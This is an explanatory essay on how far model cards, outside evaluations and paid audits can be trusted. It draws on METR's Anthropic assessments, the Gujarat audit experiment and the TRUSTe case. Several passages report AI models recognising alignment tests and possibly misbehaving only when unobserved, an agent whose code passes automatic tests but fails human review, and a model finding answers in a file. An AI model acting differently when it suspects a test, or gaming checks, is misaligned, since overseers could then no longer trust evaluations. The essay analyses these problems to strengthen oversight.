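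Choosing which benchmark results to publish can make a win much weaker evidence that a model is strong. Suppose a strong model beats its main rival on any given benchmark with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.2. If the developer chose one benchmark in advance, a win would be three times as likely for a strong model as for a weak one. Now suppose it ran ten benchmarks, with independent results, and published one that it won. A strong model would almost certainly win at least one, and a weak model would do so 89% of the time. The ratio therefore drops from 3 to 1.1, even though the published score is genuine and anyone can reproduce it.

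Developers can also choose the settings for the tests they report. Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's open harness moves the frontier to everyone*, relays Nvidia's report that Claude Opus 5 went from 30% to 100% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, when Nvidia changed only the software around the model. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) complain that laboratories often run different tests, or run the same test in different versions or with different tools and settings. When a buyer compares two developers' model cards, differences in the scores may therefore reflect the test methods more than the models.

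To check its own selection of what to report, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the card's alignment section. The review called the draft accurate but expressed reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". For example, staff had grouped three incidents together, but the card described only one individually and covered the other two in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two, and that it considered them no more worrying than the first. The review is still first-party evidence, since Anthropic made the reviewer and chose to publish its review, but readers can learn from it that there were omissions and roughly what they concerned.

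### Late, missing and rewritten cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Before then, the company said that the release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations relied on the companies' own labels for models that people were already using. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report on any model it covers no later than the model's release.

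Cards can also change after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. According to a passage that a reader copied from the first version into Hacker News' *System Card* thread, Anthropic had limited the model's usefulness for developing competing AI models, and users would not be able to see these limits at work. Two days later the company changed how the limits worked, rewrote the descriptions throughout the card, and recorded this in a changelog at the front. Without the changelog, a customer who had read the card on the first day would have had no sign that part of it was out of date.

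Other corrections were smaller. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator. In the September card, it disclosed that some results in earlier cards were mislabelled. Gray Swan, which ran those tests, had found that models reported as answering without step-by-step reasoning had been using it. Corrections like these count in a developer's favour, because long documents contain errors and a card that never changes probably still has them. But a buyer who relies on a card should keep a dated copy.

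### How much developers disclose

Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators, each for whether a company has disclosed a particular kind of information. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The fall since 2024 partly reflects how the researchers measured it. They revised the indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Six of the 13 companies did not submit their own reports, so the researchers compiled information for them, and companies that write their own tend to score higher. But at least some companies did become less open. Meta submitted a report and its score still dropped from 60 to 31, while Amazon lost only two points under the same new indicators. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not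 in 2025.

A high score on the index does not show that a company's statements are true. A company earns a point for disclosing its energy use, and it could earn that point with a wrong figure.

Products that developers build on top of models are less well documented. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Using public information and correspondence with developers, its researchers found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety-related entries. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that 25 of the agents had no published internal safety results and 23 had no evidence of third-party testing. Only four had their own system cards. Some developers may have done unpublished tests. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, according to the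 AI Agent Index website.

Smaller developers show a similar pattern. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least consistently. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, downloads rose moderately. Users seem to reward documentation, which gives developers a reason to provide it, but not necessarily to disclose faults.

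Digital Commerce 360 (2026) concludes from the agent index that most buyers have to rely on general claims about the underlying model. The clinic manager is probably in this position too. A scribe vendor might also promise on its trust page that it encrypts recordings and never trains AI on them, but the manager has only the vendor's word for that.

A two-page card of the kind Mitchell and colleagues proposed, written about the scribe itself, would be more useful. The vendor could state the version, the recordings it tested and how many notes per thousand contained an invented drug. This would still be first-party testimony, but the clinic could test it. If the vendor claimed one such note in a thousand and the clinic found two in its first fifty, the chance of finding two or more at the vendor's rate would be about 1 in 800.

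## What outside assessors can find out

A clinic that doubts a developer's figures may prefer those of outside assessors, who can report only on what the developer lets them examine. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who allow more access usually negotiate each contract individually, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. "Evaluated by outside experts" may therefore describe an afternoon with a public chatbot or eleven weeks with a company's private data.

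### What each degree of access allows

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the language model behind the clinic's scribe will give dangerous advice about drugs. With ordinary public access, the assessor can question the product and read its answers. A dangerous answer proves that the product can give one, but a refusal proves much less, because the model may not know the answer, a filter may have blocked it, or the developer may have passed the question to another model. Safety filters sent most of Anthropic's hidden-instruction tests of Fable 5.1 to an older model, so an outsider who ran them on the public product would mostly have measured the older model. Public access is still the right kind for estimating how often customers encounter a fault, because customers have the same access.

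If the developer switches off the filters, the assessor can find out what the model does without them, which matters if somebody might get past them. Comparing the model's answers with the filters on and off also shows how much the filters contribute. Some developers reveal the model's step-by-step reasoning as well, and an assessor reading it may notice that the model got a right answer by finding it in a file. But a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, so tests like these only set a minimum for what it can do. An assessor who had tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 without Nvidia's improved software would have badly underestimated the model.

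A few assessors get access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while answering. They can then calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a question would push the model towards a dangerous answer. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether it could already do something it had refused to do, or search the activations for signs that it recognises a test. But researchers still understand activations poorly, so finding no such signs is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

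Even with complete access to a model, an assessor needs the company's documents and staff to learn what the developer knows, such as which tests it ran and left out of the model card, whether the test questions were in the training data, and which unreleased models employees are already using. But the assessor is relying on testimony again. Records can be incomplete, and employees can be mistaken or loyal to the company, so it matters a lot whether the assessor or the company picks the records and the people to interview.

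In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the classic case for letting auditors do more than query a model. They argued that auditors should have access to the model's internals, as well as "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, data and the developer's own test results. Since then, some developers have expanded outside-the-box access more than access to internals. This can make sense, because the best kind of access depends on the question. For example, an assessor who wants to know how fast a company's research is moving would learn almost nothing from the model's weights.

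An easy partial substitute is to ask the developer specific questions and publish that it answered. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator, gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it assessed GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. They were still OpenAI's own claims, but a company would find it harder to explain a false answer to a precise question later than to explain not mentioning something it was never asked about.

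### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need a way to tell how much access the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of one system to continuous verification that could withstand deception.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. They could catch a model failing a test that its developer said it passed, but would probably miss a bad result the developer hadn't disclosed. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. As the levels rise, auditors assume less and examine more of the company's systems and decision-making. At AAL-4, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

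Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, so many existing assessments presumably fall short of it. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally (models no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, either technically or organisationally, and want funders and developers to pay for research and early pilots.

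The emphasis on companies comes from a worry about "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model can pass every test while its developer's staff use a stronger, untested one, or while thieves copy its weights from a badly protected server. The clinic makes a smaller error of this kind whenever it treats a good result for the underlying model as a result for the scribe.

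A level describes the audit, not the company, so the scheme would help buyers only if they saw the level and the findings together.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University describe and try out a method for ordinary organisations, whose AI systems are much smaller. It has four tools: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of those people, a rubric of good practice, and a template for the final report. The assessor interviews leaders, developers and end users, among others, and examines data, models and test results. The method is meant to combine audits of the process with audits of the product, which the clinic's vendor can buy separately.

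Kim and colleagues applied the method to a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experienced practitioners about it. They report early evidence that the method is usable in both settings and finds problems specific to each system, and that assessors need flexibility and must time the work well. These results are encouraging but limited, because the people who tried the method had designed it and two cases are too few to estimate a false pass rate. They call for larger and longer studies, and they assume, without testing it, that good process leads to good outcomes.

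### METR at Anthropic

The same evaluator can have very different access from one assessment to the next, as METR did with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. For a pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also query the model for ten business days with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report based only on the report's internal version. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing.

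METR's other project that autumn went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

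METR wanted to know whether AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic, and by how much. Its main public evidence is an index, AECI, that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty can move the estimate to anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

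The private data improved on what outsiders could have worked out. Someone looking only at released models could have argued that Anthropic had made one big jump and then carried on as before. METR could also include unreleased models, dated by when most employees got to use them, and these made a lasting change look more likely.

METR concluded from the index and everything else it saw that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was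 probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

The same access let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company had reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in the private version of the report and thought the true figure was more likely to be below that than above it, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with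 the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The August sentence contained nothing false by Anthropic's own central estimate, but it would have misled readers about how close the judgment was. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed that out.

METR (2026) had been harsher about the same section of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

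### When the best evidence is missing

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

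Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and even people who fear rapid progress have a reason to want such details kept from competitors. But a company with something to hide could give the same explanation, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart from a blacked-out paragraph. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

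Brinsa reports that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, so the redactions could hide its reasons but not reverse its verdict. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that expectations biased its finding. Anthropic had an interest in either result. A finding of fast progress could bring it new obligations under its safety policy, but investors may like fast progress, and the company had filed to sell shares.

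METR reached its verdict partly by looking at the published trend, so the two are not independent evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the true acceleration is equally likely to be about 2 or about 1.3, and judges the trend to be twice as probable if it is 2. The trend alone would raise the reader's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 67%. If METR's verdict is four times as probable when the higher figure is true, the verdict alone would raise it to 80%. Multiplying the two ratios gives 89%, which is probably too high because it counts some of the same evidence twice.

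A reader can examine the verdict's argument that scores have been rising faster. But the reasons for its claim that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration are redacted, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. That leaves the 80% figure as a guess by people who saw evidence the reader can't see, and METR itself labels it substantially uncertain.

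Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and her essay builds on a redacted conclusion to estimate how much AI has multiplied research labour at Anthropic. Anthropic's capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If capabilities are improving twice as fast but growth in compute has not sped up, the algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Developing new algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. On a simple model in which the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied the labour by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9. Since good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on roughly 10, and notes that this is close to the 12 in the staff polls.

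The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the number METR supplied. On the same assumptions, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would mean AI had multiplied researchers' labour by only about 2 to 2.6, while an acceleration of 3 would mean a factor of 16 to 25. METR would not have been surprised by either rate, and readers cannot see the evidence that might narrow the range. Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain.

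The obvious remedy is to let more people see the full version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain it, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that, for audits in general, boards, executives and sometimes regulators should get unredacted reports. If a second evaluator with no ties to METR read the same material and agreed, the public would have better grounds for believing METR without learning any secrets. An evaluator can also review the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. But METR said its practices at the time would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

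### Why a boiler is easier to test

Boiler inspectors have advantages that assessors of AI lack or have only to a lesser degree. An inspector tests a boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to perhaps one and a half times the most it will face in service. Engineers know how steel fails and agree on how to measure pressure, and the test is harsher than normal use, so a boiler that passes will also hold when nobody is watching.

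People use general language models for almost anything, so no test can be more demanding than every use, and a test may not resemble the work it is meant to represent. METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic test cases but very rarely passed human review. Anyone who saw only the automatic results would have thought the agent could do the job.

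Assessors also disagree about what to measure, and their measures become less useful over time. METR used a randomised trial to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, but reported in February that this method was no longer reliable (METR, 2026). Benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, as is increasingly happening to those in Anthropic's index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

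Finally, models can recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This may not change how a model behaves. But suppose a model suspected a test in 96% of cases, and misbehaved in half of the remaining cases but never when it suspected a test. It would misbehave in only 2% of its tests, and an assessor who took that figure at face value would underestimate by a factor of 25 how often it misbehaves when it suspects nothing. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Assessors can partly get round the problem by studying records of real use, which usually requires the developer's cooperation, or by looking for the suspicion in the model's internals.

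The clinic's scribe is more like a boiler than its underlying model is, because the scribe has one main job, an invented drug is easy to define, and an assessor can sample recordings of real consultations if patients agree. An outside test of the scribe for invented drugs would therefore have a firmer scientific basis than most of the tests METR and its peers attempt, although far fewer researchers seem to be working on it.

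### Whether deep audits are premature

A sceptic could accept everything Brundage and colleagues write about secrecy and still object to deep audits. If experts can't agree on how to measure a model's safety, giving auditors more access will produce more data but not necessarily a better verdict. An official-looking report might then reassure people more than it should, as Michael Power thought had happened with audits of hospitals and universities. Brundage and colleagues share some of this worry and warn that AI auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

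METR's November assessment supports the sceptic's case. The team had what METR called unprecedented access but still could not exclude either 1.3 or 3. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Publishing every page would have made the judgement easier to check, but not precise.

METR, however, didn't need an agreed measure of progress to compare the two August reports, because it only had to read both. Auditors also don't need one to check whether a developer left a bad test result out of its system card, whether a safeguard was running on the date the company gave, or whether an incident occurred. They can answer such questions now, and the main obstacle is access. But an auditor who says without qualification in 2026 that a model is safe overall is going further than the science allows.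 Doubts about measurement are therefore a good reason to limit what auditors certify, but not to keep them out.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Bot Mutiny, during METR's assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it split computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

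## Who pays and chooses the assessor

Anthropic chose to give METR access in autumn 2026, and it can choose a different assessor next time. METR took no fee for its longest assessment, but commercial assessors earn their income from the companies they examine. The clinic's scribe vendor, for instance, pays both the accountants who issued its SOC 2 report and the certifier that issued its ISO certificate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

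It makes sense for the supplier to choose and pay the assessor, because the supplier wants the certificate and controls access to the evidence. But an assessor that depends on the supplier's fee has a motive to pass a client that should fail, and users usually see only that the client passed.

### How the client's money leads to false passes

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $10,000 a year from a scribe vendor and will lose the next five years' business if it fails the scribe. Failing an unfit scribe would then cost the firm $50,000. If passing it would cost the firm $1 million in other business once people found out, passing it is profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 5%.

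Probably few auditors make this calculation. Max Bazerman and his co-authors, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. An honest auditor may give a good client the benefit of the doubt over an ambiguous record without noticing.

A vendor can also try several auditors, which raises the false pass rate even if every auditor is impartial. Suppose each auditor mistakenly passes 10% of unfit scribes, independently of the others. If a vendor with an unfit scribe tries up to five auditors and shows customers only a pass, it has a 41% chance of getting one (1 − 0.9^5). A vendor with a fit scribe will almost certainly get one too. The pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 instead of 9, and raises the clinic manager's confidence from 70% to 85% instead of 95%. If vendors know which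 auditors are lenient, they need only one attempt, and an auditor that wants more clients has a reason to become known for leniency.

Even a strict auditor will pass a weak product if the vendor limits the audit to a small enough part of it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Her example is plausible, although she runs Schellman, which audited OneTrust and sells AI assurance, so she gains if buyers become more selective about auditors.

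An evaluator may have helped to design the controls it examines. To fail them, it would have to criticise its own work and perhaps give up a consulting contract worth more than the audit. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the energy company, which collapsed the following year. US law now restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit.

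### When reputation is enough

An auditor's reputation can be worth more than any one client. If the audit firm in the example stood to lose $10 million instead of $1 million, a false pass would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 0.5%. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors have better incentives for this reason in markets where a few firms do most of the work. They also found some evidence that pollution auditors in India could charge more if they had a reputation for accuracy.

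Reputation keeps auditors careful only if someone discovers the undeserved passes, traces them to the auditor and takes business elsewhere. The SOC logo makes tracing difficult because it looks the same whichever accounting firm did the examination, so a clinic manager who sees only the logo cannot favour careful firms. Vendors, not clinics, hire the auditors. If vendors want only a pass, they will avoid auditors known for strictness, and they will have little reason to pay for strong attestations until customers start rejecting weak ones.

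Credit rating agencies seemed to meet these conditions better than most, because they were few and famous and put their names on their ratings. But the banks that created mortgage securities also paid for the ratings, and the mistakes took years to show. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

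The downgrades alone do not show that fees influenced the ratings, because honest agencies could also have misjudged the housing market. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide better evidence. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

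### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment affects auditors' reports comes from factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

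The system was strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

Audit prices were suspiciously low. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, an auditor could not have taken all the required measurements.

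Working with the regulator, the researchers studied all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that they found to be subject to the audit rule. They randomly assigned 233 of these plants to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 kept the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
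| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings |

The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditor, typically about ten days later. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the pollution plants actually released under both systems.

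Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and 73% of all their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limits, but the colleges found 56%.

The new rules reduced this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%. If auditors rarely reported readings within the limit as over it, the false pass rate for individual readings fell from about 65% to about 14%, and the share of reported passes that really were within the limit rose from about two-thirds to about 92%.

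Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. The new scheme paid better, but this difference within firms doesn't seem to be explained by better pay attracting more honest auditors. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and reported it more truthfully when somebody else had chosen them and might check their readings.

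Auditors still misreported some readings under the new rules. Of their particle readings, 39% fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution again. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The worst polluters accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. This is probably because plants slightly over a limit had little to fear from an accurate audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of those cases, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold.

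The estimate for pollution is also less certain than the one for false reports. It depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The researchers argue that those readings were genuine because the same plants had records of violations and did badly on other pollutants. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

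The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment could not show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. There is also good reason to doubt that any one change would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without doing a better audit. If auditors are checked but not assigned, plants can still look for a lenient one. And an assigned auditor whose fee is negotiable could demand money for a good report.

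Gujarat's regulator later adopted much of the package. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, it issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the revised scheme included a preset fee and rechecks of auditors' work. Both organisations promote this kind of research and were involved in the study, so they have an interest in describing it as influential.

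### What carries over to AI

The comparison within firms is the most useful finding for AI because it shows that a competent assessor's reports can depend heavily on who hires it. Under the old rules, auditors also had to be qualified and recertified and could be expelled, but they still misreported pollution on a large scale. A clinic should therefore not be too reassured that its vendor's auditor is qualified. The audit fee could tell it more. If reading the records, interviewing the staff and writing the report would take two auditors two weeks, a fee that covers two days is a sign that some of that work may not have been done.

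The back-checks would work well for some AI audits and badly for others. A second tester could play the same recordings to the same version of a scribe and count the invented drugs again. But a second team could spend eleven weeks on METR's question about the pace of research at Anthropic and reasonably reach a different answer. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward auditors for guessing its answer.

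Random assignment also requires enough assessors. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. A developer would also object to showing its secrets to a randomly chosen assessor. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was known to punish them. If nobody acts on a bad AI audit, better auditors may inform users without making the systems any safer.

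### TRUSTe and the firms that want a seal

In Gujarat, the law determined which plants needed an audit, but a scribe vendor mostly decides for itself whether to seek a badge. The vendors that most want one may be those that buyers have least reason to trust. Economists call this adverse selection. The usual example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to be ill.

TRUSTe began selling privacy seals to websites in the late 1990s. Unknown sites had more to gain from a seal than famous retailers, which shoppers already trusted. The economist Benjamin Edelman tested how this affected the seal's reliability in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He looked up more than half a million popular websites in SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically signed up for sites' mailing lists and downloaded their software to check for excessive junk mail and spyware.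 SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

Edelman found that the difference persisted when he compared only complex commercial sites. He also found that BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, was a mildly good sign. One weakness of the study is that SiteAdvisor did not test whether sites kept the promises in their privacy policies, which was what TRUSTe certified. But a shopper who saw the seal probably took it as a sign that the site was generally safe.

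The clinic example can show how a strict audit keeps a badge useful as evidence of fitness. Suppose vendors of unfit scribes are three times as likely to apply for a badge as vendors of fit ones, and that only scribes that pass the audit receive one. An audit that passes 90% of fit scribes and 10% of unfit ones would give the badge a likelihood ratio of 9 ÷ 3 = 3, so it would still raise the manager's confidence from 70% to 88%. A lenient audit that passes 95% of fit scribes and 80% of unfit ones would judge scribes slightly better than a coin toss, but its badge would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 and should lower the manager's confidence to 48%.

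In November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck its certified websites every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

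The false claim that TRUSTe was a non-profit matters because users might have been suspicious had they known it was for-profit. Users probably couldn't see the missing checks either, since a site looks the same whether or not anyone has rechecked it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite TRUSTe as a warning to anyone who plans to certify AI agents. They suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

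### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

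The accord set no dates. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House published some deadlines. SpaceX was now listed in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the promise to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026." The companies also promised to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no deadline requires the auditors to finish anything.

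Each company therefore hires its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring either a team of specialists for a year or a friendly consultant for a week. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the voluntary commitments the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 also called for some outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology.

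The auditor's job is also unclear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls work, and in December it became monitoring the safety of models, which is much broader. The order of the deadlines is another problem. A company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards in place, and nothing in the published deadlines stops the auditor from helping to write the standards it will audit.

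The accord's commitments are all voluntary. It mentions possible future laws, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement. A large developer could give its promise more force by copying it into the risk framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow.

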